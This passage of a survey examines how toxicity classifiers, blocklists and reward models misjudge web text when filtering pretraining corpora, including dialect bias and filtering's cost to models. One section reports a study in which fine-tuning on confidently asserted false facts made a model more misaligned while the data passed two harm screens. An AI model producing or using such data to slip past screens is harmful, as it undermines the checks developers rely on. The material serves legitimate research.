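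To get training data, Mendu and colleagues had GPT-4o label three million web pages, a million each from Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb. They discarded most of the safe pages so that the other two labels would be better represented. They report selecting 258,000 pages, although the sizes they give for their training, development and test sets add up to 281,000. HarmFormer takes up to 1,024 tokens as input and classifies them separately for each of five kinds of harm. Doubling the input length from 512 tokens raised precision and recall by only about two points each.

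HarmFormer has an overall precision of 0.88 and recall of 0.81, but its performance varies widely between kinds of harm. It works well on sexual content, which has a distinctive vocabulary. On hate and violence, it misses more than half of the pages that GPT-4o labelled toxic, and about four in ten of its flags are wrong. The overall figures are higher partly because sexual pages are common, and probably also because a toxic page flagged under the wrong kind of harm still counts as correct.

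GPT-4o also has trouble with hate and violence, where its precision is 0.73 and its recall 0.61 against the experts' labels. Mendu and colleagues attribute this to pages that only report an incident, which also cause most of HarmFormer's false positives. Such pages are difficult even for a system designed to separate discussion from promotion.

These comparisons with experts also rest on few pages. The experts labelled only 12 pages as toxic for self-inflicted harm, and the published rates imply that GPT-4o found 10 of them and wrongly flagged 7 others.

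Mendu and colleagues also used the prompt to label text written by language models. In one example, a model continues a patient's praise for a doctor who didn't have the "I know everything" attitude that doctors can have. The prompt labelled the continuation toxic, perhaps treating the remark about attitude as prejudice against doctors.

The same labels allow a rough comparison of the web before and after C4's filtering. The table gives the percentage of pages with each label in the Common Crawl and C4 samples.

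| Harm | Toxic, Common Crawl | Toxic, C4 | Topical, Common Crawl | Topical, C4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate and violence | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 2.8 |
| Ideological harm | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Sexual content | 2.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Illegal activities | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Self-inflicted harm | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.7 |

Toxic sexual pages are less than a quarter as common in C4 as they were before filtering, while toxic pages about hate or ideology are no rarer. Topical pages are roughly twice as common for every harm except sexual content, where their share is unchanged. A blocklist of mostly sexual words would produce this pattern, because it would remove pornography along with many pages about sexual health and leave most other harmful pages in place.

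The comparison is only suggestive, because C4's developers also applied quality rules that removed shopping sites and left a larger share of news. The apparent rise in toxic pages about hate could be a labelling error. C4 has more reporting on violence, and if GPT-4o mislabelled one in sixteen of the additional topical pages as toxic, that alone would explain the increase.

### Old books and newspapers

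Classifiers make other errors on historical text. Arnett and colleagues ran an existing toxicity classifier on digitised books and newspapers and examined passages with extremely high scores. A Bible passage about permitted food and tithes scored 0.99. Inscriptions from old French church bells, mostly in capital letters and garbled by the scanning software, scored 0.97. A newspaper report of a man who cut his mother's throat also scored 0.99. It warrants more caution than the other two passages, but it only reports the crime.

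The researchers suspect that archaic language raised the Bible's score, and they found that the classifier tended to give higher scores to text with many capitals. Blocklists also have problems with old text. In one collection of historical newspapers, "bitch" always referred to a female dog or another animal. Arnett and colleagues picked these examples for being striking, so the examples show what kinds of error occur but not how often.

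On the scale that Arnett and colleagues designed for their own classifier, Celadon, a passage that mentions stereotypes or violence objectively scores 0, one that implies a prejudice scores 1, and one that openly promotes hatred scores 3. The human annotators ignored slurs when scoring so that the scores would reflect a passage's views instead of its vocabulary.

Even the annotators found this hard to apply. One of their 15 passages is an old American newspaper article about a Black candidate for Congress. They gave it a 3 for racial bias because it "discusses systems" that would keep the candidate out of office. Under the scale's wording, a passage that merely discusses such systems should get 0. The article's mocking tone may justify a higher score, but the annotators didn't give that as their reason. The language models they tried as annotators had a similar problem with violence, giving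 high scores to almost any description of it.

Arnett and colleagues therefore set lenient thresholds. They add up a passage's scores for five kinds of harm. A total of 7 or more counts as toxic, and a total of 4 to 6, or a 3 that comes entirely from one kind, counts as mild toxicity. They leave all other passages alone. They argue that old public-domain text is scarce and that its historical character is part of its value.

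But this leniency also lets harmful text through. No single kind of harm can contribute more than 3 points, so a passage needs points from at least three kinds to reach 7. A pamphlet that openly promotes hatred of one race but contains no other kind of harm would score 3 and count as only mildly toxic.

### Harm without alarming words

Implicit hate suggests hostility towards a group without using slurs, threats or swear words. An example is "It was such a nice street before those families moved in." Each word is harmless, but the reader is meant to infer that the families made the street worse. Adding "not" before "such" would turn the sentence into praise for them. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* gives innuendo and microaggressions (small, often indirect slights) as examples of harm that a word list can't detect.

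*ToxiGen* (2022), by Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues, is the best-known attempt to teach classifiers to detect implicit hate. They had OpenAI's GPT-3 write about 274,000 hateful and harmless statements on 13 minority groups, and steered it away from slurs. A classifier can't do well on this data by reacting to swear words, or to a group's name, since each group appears in both kinds of statement. The approach therefore addresses both blocked topics and missed harms. However, the statements are short and mostly machine-written, unlike most web pages.

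Newer systems still have difficulty separating harmful sentences from harmless ones that resemble them, as Sabadin and colleagues found in a test covering eleven languages.

Mendu and colleagues compared several scorers on a public OpenAI test set of 522 harmful and 1,158 harmless texts. The texts are short and cover sexual content, hate, violence and self-harm. The false-positive rates in the table are calculated from the published precision and recall.

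| Scorer | Harmful texts missed | Harmless texts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 45% | 5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 19% | 29% |
| HarmFormer | 16% | 21% |
| GPT-4o with Mendu and colleagues' prompt | 9% | 16% |

Perspective rarely flags harmless text here but misses almost half of the harmful text. Llama Guard and HarmFormer catch much more but wrongly flag more than a fifth of the harmless texts. GPT-4o does better than either on both counts, so a scorer that uses context well can make fewer of both errors, but it is far more expensive to run on billions of pages. Some of the apparent errors come from differing definitions of harm, because OpenAI's annotators followed a different policy from all four scorers.

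Definitions of harm also explain part of what scorers miss on web pages. HateBERT, a model retrained on posts from banned Reddit communities, found only 29% of the toxic pages in HarmFormer's test set, even at a low threshold of 0.05. Training the same model on Mendu and colleagues' labels raised that share to 78% and its precision from 0.63 to 0.85. Many of the pages it had missed were presumably of kinds it hadn't been trained to detect, such as fraud guides and health disinformation.

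### False facts that passed two screens

Some text that a careful reader would not call harmful can still make a model behave badly. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) studied this by fine-tuning Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B (training it further on a small dataset). They taught it false facts, such as that Britain voted to remain in the European Union in 2016.

Researchers made two versions of the data for each false fact. For the first, they told a model to answer questions incorrectly, based on the false claim, and never to admit that the claim was false. For the second, they described a world in which the claim was true and told the model that it knew this. They then deleted the instructions, so both versions contained only ordinary questions and confident answers.

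For 11 of the 12 facts, Qwen gave more misaligned answers (harmful or otherwise worrying ones) to unrelated questions after training on the first version than after training on the second. Across the facts trained with the first version, Qwen became more misaligned the more it still internally represented the true fact as true, with a correlation of 0.96 on one set of test questions. The researchers conclude that training a model to assert what it doesn't believe causes the misalignment.

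They ran Llama Guard 4 and a GPT-4o harm judge on the data for seven of the facts, using 400 answers per dataset. The table also includes their results for four sets of advice used as controls.

| Training data | Flagged by Llama Guard 4 | Flagged by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| False facts (highest of any dataset) | 2.25% | 1.25% |
| Bad medical advice | 75.8% | 95.5% |
| Risky financial advice | 97.3% | 99.0% |
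| Good medical advice | 18.3% | 0% |
| Prudent financial advice | 48.8% | 0% |

The highest rates for false facts amount to nine and five answers out of 400, and most of the datasets had no flags. Neither screen distinguished the more damaging version from the other. Both screens caught the openly bad advice, so they were working. However, Llama Guard also flagged almost half of the prudent financial advice, and Villegas-Suarez and colleagues explain that its category for specialised advice responds to the topic. In the same experiment, Llama Guard thus flagged good advice because of its subject and passed data that harmed the model because the subject was not alarming.

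A simple classifier that counts words distinguished the two versions with 89% accuracy when it had been trained on examples about the same facts. On a fact that wasn't in its training examples, accuracy fell to 60%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The versions therefore differ in wording, but those differences would not help a developer spot damaging data on a new subject. A method that examines the model's internal activity detected that the data was false but could not predict which version would do more damage.

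The experiment used fine-tuning data, not a web corpus. The proposed mechanism requires a model that has already learned the true fact, whereas a model at the start of pretraining has learned nothing and will usually see a false claim among many true ones. The experiment is therefore no evidence that false web pages misalign base models. It is still good evidence that a screen for harmful content can't be relied on to predict how training on a text will affect a model. Better reading of context would not remove this form of proxy error.

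### Blocking a topic on purpose

Losing a topic, treated so far as an error, can be a reasonable choice when the developer wants to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model. The distinction between use and discussion matters less then. A researcher who describes how a virus spreads in order to stop it may convey the same facts as someone who wants to spread it, and a model can learn them from either. Missing a dangerous document may also do more harm than removing a harmless one, because facts about ordinary biology appear in many other places.

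In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this with knowledge related to biological weapons. They built a blocklist of 6,178 technical terms that a language model had extracted from scientific papers on the subject. They removed every document that contained two or more of these terms, which was 8.42% of the pretraining documents, and trained a 6.9-billion-parameter model on the rest.

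Accuracy on questions about the blocked subject, asked with the answer options hidden, fell from 36.3% to 24.4%, about the level of guessing. General performance fell only slightly, from 44.9% to 43.2% on MMLU (a broad test of academic knowledge) and by half a percentage point on average across four general tests.

Most of the removed text was probably harmless. In another version, the researchers used a trained classifier to score the documents that the blocklist flagged, and removed only those rated more likely than not to be about the subject. That version removed 0.94% of the pretraining documents. If the classifier was roughly right, only about one in nine of the documents that the blocklist removed was about the subject.

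Adding a classifier doesn't guarantee precision, though. With a much lower threshold, the two-stage filter still removed an encyclopaedia article about a college basketball tournament cut short by the Covid-19 pandemic, and a news report on oil prices during a later wave of infections. Losing such pages would hardly change a model's score on general tests like MMLU, even if the model became noticeably worse at answering questions about the pandemic's economic effects. Filtering single tokens instead of whole documents might reduce this loss.

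In its blog post *Deep Ignorance*, EleutherAI accepts this trade-off and writes that the small effect on benchmarks led it to think filtering too little is a more common problem than filtering too much. That conclusion is reasonable for this target, but the evidence comes from models of one modest size and a few tests. No blocklist can stop a model from using information in its prompt. When the researchers put a relevant scientific abstract in the prompt, the filtered models could use it to answer questions about the blocked subject.

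The result also does not justify blocking toxic text as broadly. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge because a model can learn it only from a small set of documents. Toxicity is a tendency that requires no precise knowledge, so a model may pick it up even from a filtered corpus, and removing too many examples may leave the model less able to recognise toxicity. They offer this hypothesis to explain why other researchers had less success with filtering toxic text, but did not test it directly.

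## Reward models used as harm scorers

A reward model learns from choices between replies to the same prompt, and developers mainly use its scores to train chat models. Some also use the scores to select training data. *Aligning Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), for example, describes a method that trains only on replies whose reward exceeds a fixed threshold. A developer who filtered web pages this way would be comparing documents that don't share a prompt.

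### What the comparisons teach

The usual training method rests on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that can also rate chess players from their results. It gives each reply a score r and turns the gap between two scores into a probability. For a prompt x and replies A and B:

P(A beats B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The logistic function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A gap of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. The training loss for a pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the formula assigns to the rater's choice, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains.

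This loss depends only on the gap between two scores for the same prompt. Suppose someone adds a number C(x), which depends only on the prompt, to the score of every reply:

[r(x, A) + C(x)] − [r(x, B) + C(x)] = r(x, A) − r(x, B)

Adding a constant to the scores of all replies to a prompt doesn't change the loss, because the constant cancels when two of those replies are compared. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) therefore calls the Bradley–Terry model underdetermined, meaning that many sets of scores fit the training comparisons equally well. The standard accuracy tests can't distinguish these sets either, because they also compare replies to a single prompt.

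### One threshold for unrelated texts

Suppose two reward models were trained on the same two prompts: a request for a soup recipe and a request for an insult to send to a neighbour.

| Reply | Score from model 1 | Score from model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Clear recipe | 2 | −1 |
| Muddled recipe | 1 | −2 |
| Mild insult | −1 | 3 |
| Vicious insult | −3 | 1 |

Both models assign the clear recipe a 73% chance of being preferred to the muddled one, and the mild insult an 88% chance of being preferred to the vicious one, so their training loss is the same (0.31 + 0.13 = 0.44). But a developer who deletes everything that scores below 0 would remove the insults if they used model 1 and the recipes if they used model 2.

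Reweighting has the same problem. In reward-weighted regression, adding a constant C to a text's reward multiplies its weight by exp(C/β). The two models' scores for the insults differ by 4 points, so if β is 1, using the higher scores gives the insults about 55 times as much weight as using the lower ones.

*Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compares using one reward scale for different kinds of question to using one rating system for chess, Go and poker. Results within each game can rank its players but provide no way to compare a chess player with a poker player.

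The argument doesn't apply to every system that developers call a reward model. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that labels on individual texts, such as toxicity labels, do fix the level of the scores. Korbak and colleagues used Detoxify as a reward model, but it learned from labels of this kind, so its training supports setting a threshold on its scores.

Pairwise training can also support a threshold if the pairs compare documents on different subjects. *Edu-QuRating* (2026) describes a scorer that learned from pairwise judgements of educational quality and rated 322 million rows of web text. If comparisons link documents on all subjects, the only thing left undetermined is a single constant added to every score. That constant can't change which documents score above the median, the cut-off that *Edu-QuRating* uses.

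### How comparable the scores are in practice

In practice, a reward model computes all its scores with the same weights, so similar prompts tend to get similar constants. Arbitrary differences between prompts would also be somewhat difficult to learn and wouldn't reduce the loss. Regularisation, which penalises extreme weights or scores, makes them even less likely.

However, regularisation can set the constants to values that don't suit a filter. Eisenstein and colleagues wanted to combine the scores of several reward models, so they added a penalty on the squared sum of the two scores in each pair. This pulls the average score for each pair towards 0, even when both replies are harmful. In the example above, the recipes would score 0.5 and −0.5 and the insults 1 and −1. A threshold of 0 would then keep the mild insult and delete the muddled recipe.

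*Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) tested how well reward scores compare replies to different prompts. It pooled 1,512 replies to 378 prompts and kept the 30% that each of six reward models scored highest. People had rated the replies for helpfulness from 0 to 4. The selected replies had an average rating of 3.20 to 3.33, compared with 2.83 for a random selection and 3.73 for the best possible selection. The three models trained on pairwise preferences also clearly beat random selection, with averages of 3.20 to 3.27.

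When the researchers subtracted an estimate of each prompt's average reward from its replies' scores, the selected replies became less helpful, by 0.07 to 0.33 points. The differences between prompts were therefore informative, even though pairwise training does not require them to be.

Most of the error came from choosing too many replies to some prompts and too few to others, which lowered the score by 0.36 to 0.48 points. Misordering replies to the same prompt lowered it by at most 0.06. Some of the larger loss is probably noise, because only one person rated each reply and the best possible selection benefits from ratings that are favorable by chance.

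A more controlled comparison supports the threshold argument. The researchers trained small models on the same pairs of replies, either to reproduce the human ratings or with the Bradley–Terry loss. At 1.7 billion parameters, both kinds of model picked the better of two replies to a prompt about equally often (68% and 67%). But the replies selected by the model trained on ratings had an average rating of 3.22, compared with 3.04 for the Bradley–Terry model, whose improvement over random selection was about half as large.

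Thresholds set on one dataset also usually kept a larger share of replies in another. The researchers set each model's threshold to keep 30% of the replies to half of the prompts. The thresholds kept 26% to 35% of the replies to the other half, but for five of the six models they kept 46% to 60% of the replies in a second dataset. This may be partly justified, because the replies kept from both datasets had similar average ratings. However, the share of poor replies among those kept rose from at most 3.1% to between 3.4% and 8.5%.

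In the second dataset, people's average ratings hardly differed between prompts, yet 34% to 64% of the variation in the six models' scores was between prompts. Prompt length was one source of such differences. All 17 released models in that comparison gave lower average scores to replies to longer prompts than to replies to shorter ones, by up to 0.39 standard deviations, though people rated the two groups almost equally.

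Calibration would only partly help. The tutorial *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) explains that a single reward score is not a probability and that developers need to calibrate it before using it as a safety check. But as with Perspective's scores, calibration doesn't change how texts rank against each other, so it can't correct a reward model that scores everything about one subject too low.

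### Scoring a document without a prompt

Reward models score replies to prompts, but a web page is usually not a reply to anything. A developer who scores a page with a reward model has to leave the prompt empty or make one up, and either choice removes much of what the score normally measures. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski paired replies with random prompts instead of their own, the six reward models' average scores fell by 1.1 to 3.7 standard deviations.

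They also replaced every prompt with the same generic instruction. This reduced the correlation between a model's average score for the replies to each original prompt and people's average rating of them from 0.40–0.58 to between −0.03 and 0.15. Replies to the same original prompt still received similar scores, so the models kept scoring some subjects higher than others, but these differences no longer matched people's judgements.

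Harmfulness may be easier to judge without the prompt than helpfulness is. A page of threats is harmful whatever the prompt was, but nobody can judge whether a reply is helpful without knowing what the user asked. Some harm does depend on the prompt. The reply "Yes, mix them together" is dangerous if the user asked about bleach and ammonia, but fine if they asked about flour and eggs. A web page usually includes this context, but a single sentence taken from it may not.

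Using a reward model trained on chat replies to score web pages causes further problems. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves that if people's preferences don't fit the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, the best-fitting scores depend on which replies were in the training sample. The model that best fits chat replies may therefore not be the best fit for web pages, however much data it was trained on.

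Equally accurate reward models can also disagree on unfamiliar text. Eisenstein and colleagues trained sets of 25 reward models that differed only in their random seeds, combining five pretraining seeds with five seeds for later training. The models were nearly equally accurate on familiar data, but two models from different pretraining runs chose a different best reply out of 16 more than half the time. If used to filter a corpus, two such models might also delete different parts of it.

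### Length and style

Reward models tend to give longer replies higher scores. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), another tutorial, attributes this to longer replies being more likely to contain something the annotator wanted. Eisenstein and colleagues trained models to maximise reward and found that those rewarded for summary quality wrote overly long summaries, while chat assistants overused formulaic answer formats. Combining five reward models did not prevent this, because all five made the same errors.

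A reward model biased towards length would favour a rambling essay over a two-line forum answer, even if only the essay were harmful. Deleting any document with a flagged sentence favours short documents instead.

Style affects other corpus scorers too. *Data Strategies for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that rewriting documents in the style of Wikipedia reverses the decision of FineWeb-Edu's educational classifier for about 7% of them. The figure may differ for reward models, but any scorer that scores polished prose higher is likely to miss politely worded hostility.

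### Seventeen reward models and African American English

In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on African American English (AAE). They took 1,843 examples from RewardBench, a public test in which each prompt has a better and a worse reply. They translated the prompts and replies into AAE with one program that changes grammar and another that changes spelling to imitate pronunciation.

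All 17 models became less accurate at choosing the better reply after translation. Accuracy fell by 4 percentage points on average and by 7 at most, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 models. One prompt asked for a partner's iPhone PIN. A model scored a refusal higher than the reply "1234" in mainstream English, but scored "1234" higher when the question became "What my partner iPhone PIN?" Undetermined constants don't affect this test because it compares replies to the same prompt, but it assumes that the better reply is still better after translation.

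Mire and colleagues then compared the scores for mainstream and AAE versions of the same text. On the machine-translated pairs, all 17 models gave higher scores to mainstream English, with effect sizes of 0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations. They also tested 2,365 human-written pairs, most of them AAE tweets with mainstream rewrites. On these pairs, only six models scored the mainstream versions higher, while the other 11 scored the AAE versions higher, nine of them significantly.

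Translation errors could explain much of this difference. In earlier checks, AAE speakers found each grammar rule at least 91.4% accurate. Linguistics students who spoke the dialect gave the spelling changes 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning but only 3.01 for sounding natural. One translated reply contains "uploat" instead of "upload". A reward model that penalises any misspelling would give such a reply a lower score even if it had no bias against AAE.

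Mire and colleagues give a different explanation. The human-written pairs are mostly social media posts, unlike the chat replies that the models learned from. They also came without prompts, so the team scored them with an empty prompt. The results don't distinguish between the two explanations. Adding a similar number of random misspellings to the mainstream replies would show how much of the penalty comes from spelling alone. Without that test, the machine-translated pairs are weak evidence that reward models penalise AAE itself.

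The human-written pairs are the more relevant test for pretraining, because people wrote the texts and the models scored them without a prompt. The three models that most strongly favoured AAE on these pairs were chat models that don't produce a separate reward score, so the team calculated one from how much preference training had raised the probability of the text. Among the 12 dedicated reward models, five favoured mainstream English and seven favoured AAE, all with effect sizes of 0.33 or less. A developer therefore couldn't predict the direction of the bias without testing the specific model.

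In a second analysis of the human-written texts, nine models gave lower scores to texts that a dialect detector rated as more typical of AAE. Four of these models had tended to score AAE higher in the paired test. But the second analysis compares texts on different subjects, which may have affected the scores. The paired test avoids this problem because both versions in each pair have the same content.

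### Dialect in prompts and in single words

*The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) tested ten newer reward models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, on 1,200 reasoning problems, each written in both mainstream English and AAE. Yang changed only the dialect of the problem and kept the correct answer the same, so a model that responded only to meaning would give both versions the same score.

Eight of the ten models had a statistically significant average difference. Five gave higher scores when the problem was in mainstream English and three when it was in AAE. The direction also changed with the subject. When Yang combined all ten models, mainstream English scored 0.43 points higher on algorithm problems, while AAE scored 0.08 points higher on logic and 0.14 higher on planning. Mathematics showed no significant difference.

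These effects are small, at most a quarter of a standard deviation, and models with widely spread scores have the most influence on the combined figures. Yang writes that every model's preference changes with the topic, but the published tables don't show results for each model on each topic.

Two of the models came from the same developer and were built on versions of the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The one built on the base version favoured mainstream English by 0.41 points, and the one built on the instruction-tuned version favoured AAE by 0.19 points. The choice of starting model may therefore be enough to reverse the direction of the bias.

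This test changes the prompt, and pairwise training doesn't make scores comparable across prompts. The gaps could therefore come from arbitrary constants that differ between prompts instead of a learned penalty for dialect. A filter that used these scores would still treat the two versions differently.

In another test, Yang had the models score single-token answers to the prompt "What, in one word or subword, is the greatest thing ever?" Tokens that appeared only in the dialect texts, such as "wanna" and "lil", scored higher on average than tokens that appeared only in the mainstream texts, such as "Calculate" and "regardless". For AAE, nine of the ten models showed this pattern, and the tenth showed almost no difference.

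The result is weak evidence that reward models favour AAE vocabulary, because the two sets of words differ in more than dialect and "Calculate" is an odd answer to that question. But it does make it less likely that reward models penalise full texts simply because they give dialect words low scores. A developer who tested a reward model only on isolated words could therefore miss a penalty on full sentences.

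### Tests closer to corpus scoring

No published study seems to have used a pairwise-trained reward model to score web pages and had people check which pages it wrongly scored as harmful. The closest tests involve other kinds of text or other goals. *Atla Selene Mini* (2025), which describes a model for evaluating replies, compares training data selected by reward models with random samples of the same size. Selection improved results considerably for some datasets and less for others.

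Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also trained chat models on two selections of replies, one made after subtracting each prompt's average reward and one made without subtracting it. Only 30% of the combined replies were in both selections, but two judge models found no difference between the resulting chat models. Neither selection clearly improved the chat model, which won only 50% to 51% of comparisons with its starting version, so this result doesn't show that selection is unimportant.

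The argument about undetermined constants follows from the training formula, so it applies to web pages as well as chat replies. The resulting errors may differ in size. Harmful pages may stand out from harmless ones more clearly than helpful replies do from mediocre ones, in which case a threshold would still work despite larger differences between subjects.

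## What removing misjudged text does to the model

When a filter deletes a document, the model trains without it, whether or not the scorer was right. The effect on a group's share of the corpus depends on two keep rates, the share of the group's text that survives filtering and the share of all text that does:

new share = old share × (group's keep rate / overall keep rate)

When Stranisci and Hardmeier ran C4's word list on their web samples, it removed 4.2% of the mentions of Western women and about 2.6% of all mentions. This lowered Western women's share of the mentions from 17.3% to about 17.0% (17.3% × 0.958 / 0.974).

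Small differences in removal rates add up when a developer runs several filters in a row. If each of five filters keeps 90% of a group's remaining text and 95% of all remaining text, the group's share of the dataset falls by about 5% at each step and by 24% overall.

A group's share of the dataset doesn't show how much of its text a filter removed. If a filter removes 78% of every group's text, each group's share stays the same.

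### Why losing rare text matters

Developers usually judge a base model by its loss, which measures how badly it predicts text. The loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to each token that came next. If the loss on African American English (AAE) rose by 1, the probability the model gives to the correct tokens would fall by a factor of about 2.7. But if AAE made up 0.07% of the test text, the average loss would rise by only 0.0007. The developer would probably not notice this, though people who write in AAE might well notice the change because it would affect much of what they typed.

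Losing examples also does more damage when there are few to begin with. The survey *Data Management For Training Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) gives a well-known formula for how loss depends on the size of the model and its training data. In it, having limited data adds 410.7 / D^0.28 to the loss, where D is the number of training tokens.

Keeping only 22% of the data multiplies this term by about 1.5, whatever D is. The term grows from 0.30 to 0.46 for a corpus of 156 billion tokens, the size of C4, and from 2.4 to 3.6 for one of 100 million tokens. A real model's loss on a rare dialect would rise much less than this, because most of what the model learns from other English also applies to the dialect. But the calculation illustrates why the same proportional cut can hurt a small group more than a large one.

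### Three filtered versions of C4

Welbl and colleagues at DeepMind ran the main controlled experiment on how filtering affects different groups. They trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on C4, then trained three more models of the same design, for the same number of steps, on one filtered version of C4 each. The three versions excluded every document that Perspective scored above 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05, respectively.

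These thresholds are low. Only 0.6% of C4 documents score 0.5 or higher, partly because C4's developers had already applied the blocklist. The mildest filter removed 15% of the documents, so about 96% of those it removed were less than 50% likely to be toxic by Perspective's estimate. For the strictest filter, the figure was over 99%. Welbl and colleagues recommend thresholds of 0.7 to 0.9 for content moderation. They warn that lower thresholds may interfere with Jigsaw's efforts to reduce bias, which focused on higher scores.

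Each model continued each of a large set of web prompts 25 times. Its toxicity is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations scored above 0.5 on Perspective. The table shows this share for toxic and non-toxic prompts. It also shows the loss on C4 test documents with low (below 0.1) and high (0.5 or more) scores, and the accuracy on LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can guess the last word of a passage from a novel.

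| Model | Documents kept | Toxic output, toxic prompts | Toxic output, non-toxic prompts | Loss, low-scoring text | Loss, high-scoring text | LAMBADA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 100% | 87% | 44% | 2.30 | 2.62 | 50.1% |
| Threshold 0.2 | 85% | 63% | 28% | 2.33 | 3.16 | 48.5% |
| Threshold 0.1 | 57% | 56% | 20% | 2.32 | 3.28 | 43.9% |
| Threshold 0.05 | 22% | 41% | 17% | 2.47 | 3.52 | 34.9% |
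| Unfiltered, 417 million parameters | 100% | – | – | 2.55 | 2.91 | 41.9% |

Filtering clearly reduced toxic output. More than half of the reduction came from the mildest filter, which lowered LAMBADA accuracy by only 1.6 points. Tightening the threshold from 0.2 to 0.05 lowered accuracy by another 13.6 points.

The strictest filter raised the model's overall loss to roughly that of an unfiltered model about a third of its size. The filtered model still predicted low-scoring text better than the smaller model did, but it was much worse on high-scoring text and on LAMBADA. The filter may have removed a lot of fiction, since *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* found that books contain unusually large amounts of profane and sexual text. People who rated the model's output found it about as grammatical and comprehensible as before, so a developer who only read samples could miss the damage.

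A higher loss on high-scoring text is partly what the developer wants, because a model that predicts insults poorly will write fewer of them. But Perspective also gives high scores to some harmless text, and the model presumably gets worse at predicting that too.

Welbl and colleagues don't report a model trained on a random 22% of C4, so it's impossible to tell how much of the damage to the model comes from the kind of text they removed and how much from training on less text.

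### Loss gaps between groups

A loss gap is how much worse one model predicts a set of texts than another does. Welbl and colleagues calculated it by subtracting the unfiltered model's loss from a filtered model's loss on the same texts, which accounts for any difference in difficulty that existed before filtering.

For gender and ethnicity, they used 3,204 Wikipedia sentences about male and female actors and 7,657 about Americans from four ethnic backgrounds. For dialect, they used tweets that Blodgett, Green and O'Connor's detector rated more than 80% likely to be AAE or white-aligned English.

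| Texts compared | Loss before filtering | Larger increase after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| About female actors / male actors | 3.414 / 3.412 | Female actors |
| About Hispanic Americans / European Americans | 3.46 / 3.68 | Hispanic Americans |
| In AAE / white-aligned English | 5.53 / 4.77 | AAE |

Loss increased for every group, but more for text about African Americans and Asian Americans than for text about European Americans. The paper shows the sizes of the gaps only in a chart.

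Before filtering, the model predicted text about Hispanic Americans better than text about any of the other three ethnic groups, yet filtering increased the loss on this text the most. Filtering can therefore also make a model worse at text it previously predicted relatively well.

The Wikipedia results are the clearest evidence of harm to the model, because encyclopaedia sentences about actors are seldom abusive. The tweet results are harder to interpret because the researchers didn't have people check which tweets were offensive. Perspective scored 27.9% of the AAE tweets above 0.5, compared with 15.4% of the white-aligned ones, and some of the AAE gap could come from abusive tweets that the filter was supposed to make harder for the model to predict.

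The experiment shows that filtering with Perspective hurt some groups more than others. Without a comparison with random removal, it doesn't show how much of the difference was due to Perspective's bias. If a group's text is rare, the model may get worse at it when a developer removes text of any kind. A small loss gap also wouldn't prove that a filter is unbiased.

### What human raters made of the output

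Welbl and colleagues also had people rate 300 passages from each model, with at least three raters per passage. The ratings confirmed that filtering reduced toxicity, but Perspective's scores matched the ratings less closely after filtering. The rank correlation between the two was 0.49 for the unfiltered model and 0.30 for the one with the strictest filter.

Most of the passages that still scored above 0.75 after strong detoxification were false positives, but some of these results are based on very few passages. When the researchers combined the strictest filter with two methods that act during generation, only three of the passages they prepared for rating scored in the highest range.

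Many of the remaining flagged outputs contained identity terms. The word "gay" appeared in 0.7% of all the unfiltered model's outputs, but in 4.1% of those flagged for scoring above 0.5. It appeared in 30.2% of the most strictly filtered model's flagged outputs. Between the same two models, the share of flagged outputs containing "muslim" rose from 3.9% to 11.7%. One flagged passage recommended a city for "a gay and lesbian weekend break".

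Mistakes make up a larger share of the flags when there is less abuse to find, so this doesn't mean that the filtered model wrote more about gay people or that Perspective had become more biased. One of the researchers read 50 flagged passages and judged 32% to be false positives and 34% to be toxic, with the rest unclear.

Other errors were unrelated to the subject of the text. The paper prints seven high-scoring passages from a model trained with the strictest filter. Most are harmless and cover topics such as beer and musical instruments. Five of the seven contain a word that begins with "spic", such as "spiciness" or "spiccato". Perspective may have given these passages high scores because those four letters also spell a slur against Hispanic people.

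A developer who measured progress only by Perspective's scores would see these flags as a reason to filter more. Much of the extra text they removed would be harmless text that triggered the same errors.

Filtering may also benefit AAE speakers. Welbl and colleagues used AAE and white-aligned tweets as prompts and had people rate the toxicity of 100 continuations for each model and dialect on a scale from 0 to 1. With filtering, the average fell from 0.11 to 0.02 after AAE prompts and from 0.10 to 0.04 after white-aligned ones. Both reductions are less than twice their standard error, so the samples are too small to establish either firmly.

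Perspective rated the same two models' continuations of AAE prompts as more toxic than their continuations of white-aligned prompts, both before and after filtering, whereas human raters found little difference. An automatic test would therefore have suggested a remaining problem with AAE that the raters didn't see.

### Recognising toxic text

A model that has seen little toxic text is also worse at recognising it. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on a version of C4 built without the blocklist and filtered with Perspective at five thresholds. It then fine-tuned each model to identify toxic language in several datasets.

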